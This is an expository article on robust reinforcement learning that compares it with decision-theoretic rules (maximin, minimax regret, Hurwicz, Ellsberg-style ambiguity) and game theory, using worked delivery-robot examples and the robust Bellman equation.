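# Robust reinforcement learning compared with what decision theory and game theory recommend

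## What is robust reinforcement learning meant to achieve?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns to act by trial and error. The agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Much of this practice happens in simulators, where a crash does no damage. Robust reinforcement learning deals with what happens when the agent leaves the simulator and the world differs from the one it practised in. *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 review of the field by Moos, Hansel and colleagues, defines robustness as the ability to cope with variations or uncertainty in one's environment.

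Robust reinforcement learning borrows from two older fields that already included advice for an agent in this position. Decision theory studies how to choose without knowing what the choice will lead to, and game theory studies how to choose when the result also depends on what somebody else does. A small example is the easiest way to see what robust reinforcement learning takes from each.

### A robot with a correct map of the odds

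Suppose engineers train a delivery robot in a simulated city and then send it onto real roads. The standard model of its task is a Markov decision process, which has five parts. The states are the situations the robot can be in, including its location, its remaining charge and whether a pedestrian blocks the way. The actions are what it can do in each state. The transition model gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. For example, driving forward on wet cobbles might succeed with probability 0.8 and leave the robot where it was with probability 0.2. The reward is a number attached to each step, such as 1 for reaching the customer's door. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying a reward *t* steps from now by γ to the power *t*. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next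 depend only on the current state and action.

A policy is a rule that gives the robot's action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. The return is the discounted sum of rewards over an episode. It varies from run to run, so the usual aim is to maximize its average, the expected return. R(π, P) denotes the expected return of policy π under transition model P, and most of the difficulties discussed later come from P.

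When P is known, the Bellman equation settles the matter. Let V(s) stand for the best expected return from state s onwards. Then

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, a state is worth what its best action brings in now plus the discounted worth of wherever that action leads. The equation has exactly one solution, and repeated substitution finds it: start from any guess for V, put it into the right-hand side, and each pass shrinks the largest error by at least the factor γ. A policy that takes the maximising action in every state is optimal. It need not randomise, because a mixture of actions is worth the average of their values, and an average cannot beat the best of them. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces this machinery to inventory problems of the late 1940s and 1950s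 and credits Richard Bellman with the name "dynamic programming".

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) solves the Bellman equation for a corridor of three cells. Each step forward succeeds with probability 0.8, and a failed step leaves the agent in place. Reaching the door in the last cell earns 1, and γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, V = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × V, so V is about 0.976. From the first cell, it is about 0.857. The best policy is to go forward everywhere.

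### The same robot with the wrong odds

Suppose the real street is icier than the simulated one and a step succeeds only half the time. The value of the middle cell falls to about 0.909 and the value of the far end to 0.744, but going forward is still best. An error in the transition model doesn't change the choice of action as long as the ranking of the actions stays the same.

A policy that is optimal in the simulator is not always optimal in the real world. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, an agent chooses between two actions, each of which can lead to a state worth 10 or a state worth 0. For the robot, these could be a shortcut across a market square and a longer ring road. The ring road leads to the better state with probability exactly 0.7. The shortcut does so with a probability somewhere between 0.6 and 0.9, and the simulator uses the midpoint, 0.75. In the simulator the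 shortcut is worth 7.5 and the ring road 7.0, so the optimal policy takes the shortcut. If the shortcut's true probability is 0.6, it is worth 6.0, and the robot would have done better on the ring road.

Small errors also compound over a long task. If a trip has thirty crossings and the robot has a 99% chance of clearing each one in the simulator, it should finish 74% of its trips. If the true chance is 95%, it finishes 21%. Grand-Clément points out that the return depends on products of transition probabilities, and that a policy that does well under an estimated model may not do well under another model close to it.

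Engineers call the resulting loss the sim-to-real gap. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a policy's score in the simulator minus its score on the same measure in the real environment. The paper sorts the causes by where the two environments differ: in what the agent observes, how its actions take effect, the transitions, or the reward. Not every failure on a real road comes from the transition model. In *Vid2Sim* (2025), a baseline navigation policy trained on mesh-rendered images of streets scored 0% on every real-world test, which is a gap in observation. *NavRL++* (2026) took a navigation policy from a clean simulator and added one disturbance at a time. Perception failures did the most harm, lowering the success rate by more than 5% at every density of obstacles. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey,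 adds another cause, which is that real people do not behave as the simulated ones did. For the robot, this is a gap in the transitions, because pedestrians help determine the next state.

Most of the theory of robust reinforcement learning concerns the transition model, though there are versions for all of these. Ordinary reinforcement learning techniques depend on the training and deployment environments being the same, as Wang, Si and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*.

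### Risk and ambiguity

The two routes across town also differ in how much the robot's makers know about the odds of failure. On the ring road, they know that the robot fails on three trips in ten. This is risk, where outcomes vary but their probabilities are known. On the market square, they know only a range for the odds, which is ambiguity. Moos and colleagues make the same distinction between uncertain outcomes with a known distribution and uncertainty about the distribution.

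Over a thousand deliveries, risk mostly averages out, but ambiguity may not. If the true figure for the square is 0.6, it is 0.6 on every trip, and the loss grows with the number of trips.

Garrido-Merchán holds that no amount of data about the shortcut's average outcome would settle the disagreement between the two choices, because one is based on the average and the other on the worst case. That seems right if the odds vary within the range, for example if they are worse on market days than on Sundays. But if the probability is fixed and just hasn't been measured, enough crossings would reveal it, and the ambiguity would become plain risk. The robot's makers still have to choose a policy before those crossings take place.

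### Nature as an opponent

The designer can specify an uncertainty set, which contains all the transition models that seem plausible, instead of trusting just one. The designer usually builds this set around a single best guess, called the nominal model. In *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the nominal model is the simulator. Grand-Clément gives a simple version of the set that includes every model whose transition probabilities are within some ε of the frequencies in a batch of data, with a smaller ε for transitions that the data cover well.

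The robust problem is then

max over π of min over P in the set of R(π, P).

Robust reinforcement learning aims to find the maximin policy, the one whose worst result across the transition models in the set is highest. Papers that count losses instead of rewards call it minimax. For the robot, the maximin policy is to take the ring road, which has a worst case of 7.0, against 6.0 for the alternative.

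Researchers often describe the inner minimisation as the move of an adversary, called "Nature", who sees the policy and then picks P to minimise its return. The adversary is a way of computing a guarantee. If a policy earns 7.0 against the worst model in the set, it earns at least 7.0 under every other model in the set. The guarantee does not cover models outside the set, so how widely the designer draws the set matters a great deal. Wang and colleagues point out that a weak adversary misses changes the agent will meet in deployment, while one that is too strong makes the agent uselessly cautious, because it prepares for things that will never happen.

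Control engineers had reached a similar idea by the 1980s with H∞-control, which minimises a system's sensitivity to the worst possible disturbance. Many robust problems are also literally games against an adversary. Garrido-Merchán states that a robust Markov decision process is a two-player game, with the same equation for its solution, provided that the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary can choose the worst transition model separately in each state. The theory of such games therefore applies to these robust problems.

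### Matching pennies

A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains, the other loses. A simple example is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. The first player wins a penny from the second if the sides match and loses one if they differ.

In this game, a player who commits to a fixed choice loses to an opponent who can respond to it. If the first player always shows heads, the second wins every round by showing tails, and the first can likewise win every round by matching a predictable second player. With fixed choices, the first player can therefore guarantee a payoff of only −1, and the second cannot guarantee keeping the first player's payoff below +1.

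Randomising closes the gap. A mixed strategy is a policy that gives each action a probability. If the first player shows heads with probability p and the second with probability q, the first player's average winnings per round are

(2p − 1)(2q − 1).

At p = ½ this is zero whatever q is, and at q = ½ it is zero whatever p is. Each player can therefore secure an average of 0, and neither can secure more. Von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, proved that in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions, once mixed strategies are allowed, the highest average payoff one player can guarantee equals the lowest to which the other can hold them. This is the minimax theorem, and the common number is called the value of the game, which is 0 for matching pennies.

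If the first player shows heads 70% of the time, the second player's best response (the policy that does best against a fixed opponent) is to show tails every time. The first player then wins 30% of rounds and loses 70%, an average loss of 0.4 a round. The policy's exploitability is therefore 0.4, the amount a best-responding opponent can win from it beyond the value of the game. The half-and-half policy has an exploitability of 0.

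A best response to one policy can do badly against another. In matching pennies, always playing tails exploits an opponent who plays heads 70% of the time, but it loses every round once that opponent notices and switches to tails. An equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own. The only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads and tails with equal probability. In two-player zero-sum games, a player's equilibrium policies are exactly its maximin policies, the ones that maximise its worst-case payoff. The two can differ in games with more players or with payoffs that do not sum to zero.

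A safe policy can win less against a weak opponent. In matching pennies, if the opponent always shows heads, the 70% policy wins an average of 0.4 a round, while half-and-half wins nothing. The 70% policy scores +0.4 or −0.4 depending on the opponent, so a good score against one opponent is not evidence of low exploitability. Garrido-Merchán describes a longer game with a value of 4.74 in which a fixed pair of policies gives the first player 6.71. The first player gets more than the game's value because the opponent is not playing a best response.

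The arithmetic is the same when nature is the opponent. Nature's best response to the shortcut is the transition model in which the square works 60% of the time. Under that model, the shortcut yields 1.0 less than the 7.0 the robot could have guaranteed.

### From a recommendation to a trained agent

A recommendation is a rule for choosing a policy, given what is known. The rule "Maximise the expected return under the nominal model" sends the robot across the square, while "Maximise the worst-case return over the uncertainty set" sends it round by the ring road. Decision theory has further rules for unknown probabilities, such as keeping regret small. None of these rules includes a method for finding the policy it recommends. A game theorist can treat an equilibrium as a condition that policies either satisfy or don't, without claiming that anyone will ever find policies that satisfy it.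 Someone who trains agents has to find them, and can fall short in three separate ways.

Training can optimize the wrong rule. Suppose the robot's owner wants the best worst-case return, but the training procedure draws the square's success rate at random between 0.6 and 0.9 and rewards the average return. The average success rate is 0.75, which is high enough that even a flawless training run produces a robot that takes the shortcut. Its guaranteed return is 6.0, although 7.0 was available, and longer training will not change that.

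A learner can *fail to solve the problem* even when its objective is the recommended one, because training can end at a policy that isn't the solution. For example, a learner looking for the equilibrium of matching pennies might settle on playing heads 70% of the time instead of 50%. In a game with millions of states, nobody can spot this kind of error by looking at the policy.

*Overestimating the solution.* Suppose a tester tries the shortcut with success rates of 0.75, 0.8 and 0.85 and reports a worst case of 7.5, when the true worst case is 6.0. An incomplete search for bad conditions can only err in this direction, because the lowest return it finds can't be below the true minimum. The tester's figures also make the shortcut look safer than the ring road, so the tester fails to notice the wrong rule as well.

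## What should an agent do when it does not know the odds?

The choice between the shortcut and the ring road showed how two rules differ, one based on the average return and the other on the worst. Decision theorists have proposed several more, and a slightly larger example shows how they differ. Suppose the delivery robot's makers have prepared three driving policies, Bold, Hedge and Safe. The roads will be either dry or icy tomorrow, but the robot must commit to a policy tonight, and nobody knows the odds. The "Dry" and "Icy" columns give each policy's expected return on each kind of road.

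| Policy | Dry | Icy | Average of the two | Worst return | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Hedge | 13 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| Safe | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The other three columns each belong to a decision rule, and each has a different winner.

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, note that nearly all researchers agree that the first step is to discard dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some other policy does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. This step eliminates none of the robot's policies, because Bold is best on dry roads, Safe is best on ice, and Hedge beats Bold on ice and beats Safe on dry roads. Researchers disagree about how to choose among the policies that remain.

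### The classical rules

One answer is to put probabilities on the worlds anyway. A prior π is a probability distribution that expresses the agent's own degrees of belief, and the rule is

max over a of Σ π(s) · u(a, s)

where s runs over the possible worlds and u(a, s) is the utility of policy a in world s. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and here it is simply the return. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book whose first edition came out in 1954, based this rule on postulates about preference. Anyone whose choices satisfy them acts as if maximising expected utility under some prior. The postulates don't say which prior. If the robot's makers treat dry and icy as equally likely, they choose Bold, with an average of 10. If ice has probability p, Bold earns 20(1 − p), Hedge earns 13 − 8p and Safe earns 8. Bold is then best for p below 7/12 (about 0.58), Safe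 is best above 5/8, and Hedge is best only in the narrow band between.

The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that needs no prior, the maximin rule:

max over a of min over s of u(a, s).

It selects Safe, whose worst return is 8.

Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize, proposed a compromise. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty (2020)* traces it to short notes that he wrote in 1951 for the Cowles Commission, an economics research body. Each policy gets the score

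α · (its worst return) + (1 − α) · (its best return)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of pessimism. At α = 1 this is maximin. At α = 0.6 the scores are 8 for Bold, 8.2 for Hedge and 8 for Safe, so Hedge wins narrowly. In this table α works exactly like a probability of ice, because no policy does worse on dry roads than on ice. With a third kind of weather the resemblance would break down, since Hurwicz's score ignores everything between the best and the worst.

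Savage proposed the last of the classical rules in a 1951 review of Wald's work. He objected to looking only at the worst world, where even a perfect choice might earn little, and suggested looking at the shortfall from the best available choice. The minimax-regret rule is

min over a of max over s of [ max over d of u(d, s) − u(a, s) ].

On dry roads the best return is 20, so the regrets are 0 for Bold, 7 for Hedge and 12 for Safe. On ice the best return is 8, so the regrets are 8, 3 and 0. The rule picks Hedge because its maximum regret, 7, is the smallest. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) recommend the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision afterwards.

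Subtracting the best achievable return can also change what an agent does with data. Savage discusses an example from the statisticians Hodges and Lehmann. A person watches n tosses of a coin whose probability of heads, p, is unknown, and then names a number q between 0 and 1. The fine is (1 − q)² if the next toss lands heads and q² if it lands tails, so the expected fine is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Answering ½ makes the expected fine ¼ whatever p is, and any other answer makes it higher if the coin is fair. The maximin answer is therefore ½, even after a hundred heads in a row. Even someone who knew p would face an expected fine of p(1 − p). Regret subtracts that amount and leaves (q − p)², which the person can reduce by using the tosses. The minimax-regret answer holds the expected regret at 1/(4(1 + √n)²) for every coin. After 100 tosses that is about 0.002, while the regret from always answering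 ½ can be as high as 0.25. Savage concluded that the charge of extreme pessimism was fair against maximin applied to returns, but not against the regret version.

### Tossing a coin between policies

Randomising helped in matching pennies, and it helps here too if the aim is low regret. Suppose the robot drives Hedge with probability h and Bold otherwise. Its expected regret is 7h on dry roads and 3h + 8(1 − h) on ice. At h = 2/3 both equal 4.67, below the worst-case regret of 7 from always driving Hedge.

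No other mixture has a lower maximum regret. If ice had probability 7/12, Bold and Hedge would each have an average regret of 4.67, and Safe would have 5. Any mixture of the three would then average at least 4.67 across the two worlds, so its regret must be at least 4.67 in one of them.

Maximin still selects plain Safe. Both other policies earn less than 8 on ice, so mixing either of them in lowers the worst case.

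The figure of 4.67 is an average over the outcomes of the robot's coin flip, and it holds as long as the weather doesn't depend on how the coin lands. On any one morning the robot drives either Hedge or Bold, so the regret for that morning may still be 7 or 8.

### What each rule gives up

Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, compared rules of this kind by their axioms, general properties that a sensible rule might have. Some are hard to object to, such as the axiom that a policy should rank above another if it does better in every world, or that the labels on the worlds shouldn't matter. Other axioms sound just as harmless, but each of the classical rules breaks at least one of them.

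Adding or removing a policy shouldn't change the ranking of the others, but under minimax regret it can. If the makers withdraw Safe, the best return on ice drops from 8 to 5, so Bold's regret on ice falls to 5 and Hedge's to 0. The regrets on dry roads stay at 0 and 7. Bold's largest regret is now 5 and Hedge's is still 7, so the choice moves from Hedge to Bold, even though Safe was not the choice before. Randomising makes the change smaller but doesn't remove it, and Hedge's share falls from 2/3 to 5/12. The statistician Herman Chernoff pressed this objection, and Savage describes a severe case in which an extra option shifts the solution to options that the old solution didn't use, while the extra option itself goes unused. A defender can answer that regret measures avoidable loss, and that a robot that earns nothing on ice could have earned 8 with Safe available but only 5 without it.

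Splitting one world into two with identical returns also shouldn't change an agent's choice, but it can if the agent assigns equal probabilities out of ignorance. Suppose "icy" is divided into "black ice" and "packed snow", with the same returns under each. With three equally likely worlds, the expected returns are 6.67 for Bold, 7.67 for Hedge and 8 for Safe, so the choice changes from Bold to Safe. An agent with a considered prior can avoid this by dividing its old probability of ice between the two new worlds, but that requires an opinion about how likely ice is, which the equal-probability rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

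The third axiom concerns a bonus paid in one world whatever the agent does. Suppose the city pays the robot's owner 10 on icy days. The returns on ice for Bold, Hedge and Safe become 10, 15 and 18, and their worst cases become 10, 13 and 8. Maximin's choice changes from Safe to Hedge, and the choice under Hurwicz's rule with α = 0.6 changes from Hedge to Bold, but the regrets don't change.

Finally, tossing a coin between two equally good policies shouldn't be worse than choosing either one, but under Hurwicz's rule it can be. Suppose two policies return (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) across three worlds. With α = ¼, each policy scores ¾. A fair coin between them returns (½, ½, 0) on average, which scores only ⅜.

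| Rule | Adding a policy leaves the ranking alone | Splitting a world leaves it alone | A bonus in one world leaves it alone | Mixing equals does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximin | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hurwicz | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Minimax regret | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The choice between maximin and minimax regret depends on which failure seems more tolerable. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) makes this precise, starting from a core of Milnor's axioms that both rules satisfy. Maximin is the only rule that satisfies this core along with a mild condition about risks that are the same in every world and a requirement that adding policies never changes how the existing ones are ranked. If that last requirement is weakened and unavoidable risks must never affect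 the ranking, even when they differ between worlds, only minimax regret remains.

Puppe and Schlag also found a gap in the axiomatic case for pessimism. The proof that maximin is the only rule satisfying Milnor's axioms requires the possible payoffs in different worlds to overlap. If every possible return on ice were below every possible return on a dry road, a rule that ignored the ice and compared only the dry-road returns would also satisfy the axioms.

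Probably no rule avoids all of these problems. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proves an impossibility result. Suppose two policies return (2, 1) and (1, 2) across two worlds. By symmetry they are equally good. Splitting the second world in two gives (2, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 2), which should still be equally good. By symmetry, a third policy, (2, 2, 1), is as good as (1, 2, 2), and therefore as good as (2, 1, 1). But (2, 2, 1) is never worse than (2, 1, 1) and is better in the middle world, so it should be the better policy, which is a contradiction. Maximin avoids the contradiction by treating those two policies as tied, so it can't recommend an improvement that makes no world worse if the worst case stays the same. Breaking such ties by the next-worst world fixes this, but makes the rule sensitive to how finely the worlds are split.

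### Ellsberg's urn

All of these rules assume the agent has either a single prior or no probabilities at all. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, whom Dominitz and Manski credit with the word "ambiguity" in the sense used here, described a case between the two. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet on its color wins a prize.

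Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No prior fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, while the second implies the reverse, since both of its options include yellow. Both preferred bets have known odds, 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published a rule in 1989 that permits this pattern. The agent has a set C of priors instead of one and judges each option by its lowest expected utility across the set:

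max over a of min over π in C of Σ π(s) · u(a, s).

If the agent allows any number of black balls from 0 to 60, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black is worth 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" is worth 1/3. The rule is the same as expected utility when C contains a single prior, and the same as maximin when C contains every possible prior. Under this rule, the robot chooses Bold if the probability of ice could be as high as 0.5, Hedge if it could be as high as 0.6, and Safe if it could be as high as 0.7. The objective of robust reinforcement learning has the same form, because R(π, P) is already an average under the transition model P, and the objective takes its lowest value over a set of such models.

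Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent, two macroeconomists, drew on robust control for an agent that has one best-guess model q and doesn't fully trust it. Their multiplier preferences score an option by

min over p of [ Σ p(s) · u(a, s) + θ · D(p‖q) ]

where D(p‖q) = Σ p(s) log(p(s)/q(s)) measures how far p departs from q. Nature may use any probabilities it likes, but must pay for moving away from the best guess, at a price θ. If q gives dry and icy equal odds, θ = 100 leads to Bold, θ = 10 to Hedge and θ = 5 to Safe. The same score is also known as the entropic risk measure, which raises the question of whether it expresses distrust of a model or plain dislike of risk. Ellsberg's urn brings the problem out. If the penalty applies to the three colours, with a best guess of 1/3 each, red and black come out equal. The rule matches the common choices only if the distrust concerns the contents of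 the urn and not the draw.

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji (2005) separated the two attitudes explicitly. In their smooth model the agent has a belief μ about which set of odds is correct, and maximises

Σ μ(p) · φ( Σ p(s) · u(a, s) ).

The inner sum is expected utility under one set of odds. The agent applies φ to each of these expected utilities and then averages the results. If φ is concave, meaning that it flattens as its input rises, the agent dislikes bets whose expected utility varies across the possible odds. Suppose φ is the square root and the agent thinks that the sixty balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow. Red then scores 0.58 against 0.41 for black, and "black or yellow" scores 0.82 against 0.79 for "red or yellow". With a straight-line φ, the rule is ordinary expected utility, and the more sharply φ curves, the closer the rule comes to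 maximin over the odds to which μ gives positive probability.

### Should unlikely worlds count for less?

The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that maximin fails in everyday life. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so under maximin the New Yorker should stay, however good the Chicago job is and however unlikely the crash. By the same reasoning, nobody should cross a street. Harsanyi added that maximin leads to sensible choices only when maximizing expected utility leads to nearly the same ones.

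The example depends on treating the crash as a separate world in which the plane is certain to go down. In robust reinforcement learning, each world usually includes accidents with some probability, and the worst world is the one with the lowest expected utility. Suppose the Chicago job is worth 100, the New York job 60 and death −1,000,000, and the probability of a crash is at most one in a million. Chicago's worst expected utility is then about 99, which is more than New York's 60, so the traveller flies.

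This answers the story but not the whole objection, because maximin still does not account for how likely each world in the designer's set is. If the robot's makers learned that ice came one day in a hundred, Bold would average 19.8, but maximin would still select Safe, which scores 8. They could narrow the set to odds near one in a hundred, but they would have to judge probabilities to decide where the set ends.

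Bayesians, who hold that a rational agent always has a prior, extend the criticism to ambiguity aversion in general. Howard Raiffa replied to Ellsberg in 1961 with an example in which a bettor with the common preferences chooses between two plans that depend on a coin toss. Plan A is to bet on red if the coin lands heads and on "black or yellow" if it lands tails. Plan B is to bet on black if heads and on "red or yellow" if tails. The bettor prefers A's bet whichever way the coin lands, yet both plans win with probability exactly ½ whatever the colour of the ball. A defender of ambiguity aversion can accept that the plans are equally good and deny that a plan must be better whenever each of its branches is better. The two bets in plan B hedge each other, since black balls help one and hurt the other, and a bettor who worries about the contents of the urn has reason to value that hedge.

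New information can also make the bettor's choices inconsistent over time. Suppose the bettor has chosen "black or yellow" and then hears that the ball is not yellow. The choice is now between black and red, and a bettor who updates every prior in the set will prefer red and want to switch. Such a bettor breaks a plan that was best when made, or might pay not to hear the news. Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein (2009) regard such anomalies as a reason to reject the whole approach. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider (2003) had shown that plans stay consistent if the set of priors is rectangular, so that the worst odds at each stage can be chosen separately. But enlarging the urn's set in this way makes "red or yellow" the better bet from the start, so the theory no longer explains one of the choices it was meant to explain.

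­An agent that acts over many steps keeps receiving news, so it can face the bettor's conflict again and again.

### Manski's case for minimax regret

Charles Manski, an econometrician, has argued for minimax regret for two decades, mostly in connection with medical and social policy. He and Dominitz argue that there is often little credible basis for choosing a prior, and they use the phrase "incredible certitude" for conclusions that rest on such assumptions. For the robot, a fifty-fifty prior leads to Bold, which earns nothing if the ice arrives. Manski also argues that maximum regret has a useful meaning, as the furthest a policy can fall below the best possible choice in any of the worlds under consideration.

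They don't claim to have proved other rules irrational. In their view, decision theory leaves the choice among Bayesian, maximin and minimax-regret rules to the decision maker's preferences. They care more about whether the set of worlds is realistic, since a set that is too small builds in false information and one that is too large discards real information.

Maximin has a particular weakness in the problems Manski studies. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, consider a policymaker who picks a treatment after seeing trial results, and note that often every rule is a maximin rule. If the set includes a world where all the treatments always fail, every rule has a worst case of zero, so maximin cannot rank the rules, whatever the trial data show. Regret in that world is also zero, so a rule's maximum regret depends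 on the worlds where the choice of treatment matters. Minimax regret can lead to quite ordinary advice. Atanasov, Mallmann-Trenn and Seven (2025), in *Decision-Making Under Complete Uncertainty*, study somebody choosing between two products, each with one review and two possible ratings. Picking the better-rated product, and tossing a coin if they tie, keeps the expected regret to at most 1/8 of a rating point, and no strategy has a lower maximum.

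Savage, who had proposed the rule, lost faith in it. He compared two estimates of a coin's bias from about 100,000 tosses. Under a squared-error loss, the minimax estimate beats the plain fraction of heads by only 0.64% when the coin is fair. When the probability of heads is 0.6, the plain fraction is 3.5% better, and its advantage grows as the coin becomes more biased. Few people would accept worse estimates for nearly every coin in return for a tiny gain near one half, unless they strongly expected the coin to be fair. Savage concluded that the judgement had depended on personal probabilities all along, and his preface to the second edition lists minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. Using regret removes the pessimism about worlds where nothing can go well, but a single world, however improbable, can still determine the choice.

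Guggenberger and Huang report that Manski considers computation the main obstacle to using statistical decision theory. They treat minimax regret as a zero-sum game against nature and let each side repeatedly play a best response to the other's past moves. In a test with 300 observations on each of two treatments, the number of candidate rules had more than 13,000 digits. Their program took 51 minutes on a desktop computer to match the known minimum, a regret of 0.00694. The policymaker's best response took little computation to find, but finding nature's required searching a grid of possible worlds, and the computation for that search grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities.

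## How is a worst-case policy worked out when decisions follow one another?

The robot's makers could compare Bold, Hedge and Safe in a table because there were only three policies and two kinds of road. A robot that chooses among four actions in each of twenty places has 4²⁰ (about a trillion) deterministic policies, and each needs its own search for the worst transition model. When the transition model is known, the Bellman equation avoids the need to list every policy by dealing with one state at a time. A similar equation exists for the worst case, but it gives the right answer only if the uncertainty set has a particular shape.

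A robust Markov decision process has the same states, actions, rewards and discount factor as an ordinary one, but it replaces the single transition model with an uncertainty set 𝒫. The aim is still to find the maximin policy, the π with the highest worst-case R(π, P) over all P in 𝒫. The policy may depend on everything the robot has seen so far, while nature picks one P at the start and keeps it. Research on the problem goes back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave, and most current work builds on two 2005 papers, one by Garud Iyengar and one by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

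### The robust Bellman equation

Both 2005 papers use a version of this equation:

V(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here 𝒫(s, a) contains every probability distribution over the next state that the designer finds plausible after action a in state s. The robot takes the action whose worst plausible result is best, and V(s′) already accounts for nature's later choices.

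The robot in the three-cell corridor now has two actions. Driving succeeds with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, and creeping succeeds with probability exactly 0.6. The reward at the door is again 1, and γ = 0.9. Robust value iteration uses the same repeated substitution as before, here starting from a value of zero in every cell. On the first pass, driving from the middle cell is worth 0.5 at worst and creeping is worth 0.6, so V becomes 0.6. On the second pass, driving is worth p + (1 − p) × 0.9 × 0.6, which has a minimum of 0.77 at p = 0.5. Creeping is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.816, so it is again the better choice.

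| Pass | Middle cell | First cell | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.938 |
| 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.791 |
| 2 | 0.816 | 0.324 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.894 | 0.557 | 0.234 |
| Limit | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0 |

In a simulator set to the midpoint, 0.7, driving is the better choice from the middle cell, worth 0.959 compared with 0.938 for creeping. If the true figure is 0.5, driving is worth only 0.909, while creeping is still worth 0.938.

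The values converge for the same reason as in the ordinary case. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most δ in every state. For any one action and any one transition model, the right-hand side is a reward plus γ times an average of next-state values, so the two results differ by at most γδ. Taking the lowest over models and then the highest over actions can't widen that gap. Each pass therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, and only one V can solve the equation. Grand-Clément's bound on the number of passes is 64 for an error of 0.01 in this corridor. With γ = 0.99 it would be 870, so giving more weight to later rewards takes more computing.

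In the corridor, the worst case is always the lowest success rate. On a larger map, the worst probabilities depend on the current V, so the program has to search for them again in every state on every pass.

### Which choices nature may combine

The convergence argument works for any uncertainty set, so the equation always has a solution. But the solution is not always the worst-case return, because the equation lets nature choose separately in each state, and the combined choices might not form a model in 𝒫.

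Rectangularity rules this out. A set is sa-rectangular if nature may choose the probabilities independently for each state-action pair. Under a broader condition, s-rectangularity, nature may choose independently for each state, but the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other. The term "s-rectangular" comes from a 2013 paper by Wolfram Wiesemann, Daniel Kuhn and Berç Rustem.

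Under either condition, finding the worst model for a fixed policy is a Markov decision process. Nature is the agent, its actions in a state are the transition probabilities it may choose there, and its reward is the negative of the robot's reward. Rectangularity lets nature choose in each state independently of its choices in other states, as an ordinary agent can.

The two conditions can lead to different policies. Suppose the robot stands at a junction where street A leads to a customer worth 10 with probability 0.8 and street B with probability 0.7, and the makers think these figures might be too high. If either figure could be 0.3 too high regardless of the other, the set is sa-rectangular. The worst cases are then 5 for A and 4 for B, so the robot takes A. Now suppose the two errors can't add up to more than 0.3, perhaps because one roadworks crew causes both. This set is s-rectangular.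 Always taking A still guarantees only 5, because the whole 0.3 error could fall on A. But if the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin, its estimated average success rate is 0.75, and the errors can lower that by at most 0.15, however they are divided between the streets, so the robot is guaranteed an expected 6.

In game terms, an sa-rectangular nature moves after seeing the robot's action. It can choose the worst reply to each action, so a mixture of actions is worth the average of their worst cases. The best single action is at least as good, so the robot never needs to randomise. An s-rectangular nature moves at the same time as the robot. It knows the probabilities the robot uses but not which action will be drawn, as in matching pennies, so the robot may need to randomise. Grand-Clément shows that the number of actions the robot must mix in a state is at most one more than the number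 of independent quantities nature controls there. The probabilities can be irrational even when the problem is simple. In one of his examples, with two states and whole-number rewards, the only optimal policy picks an action with probability √3 − 1.

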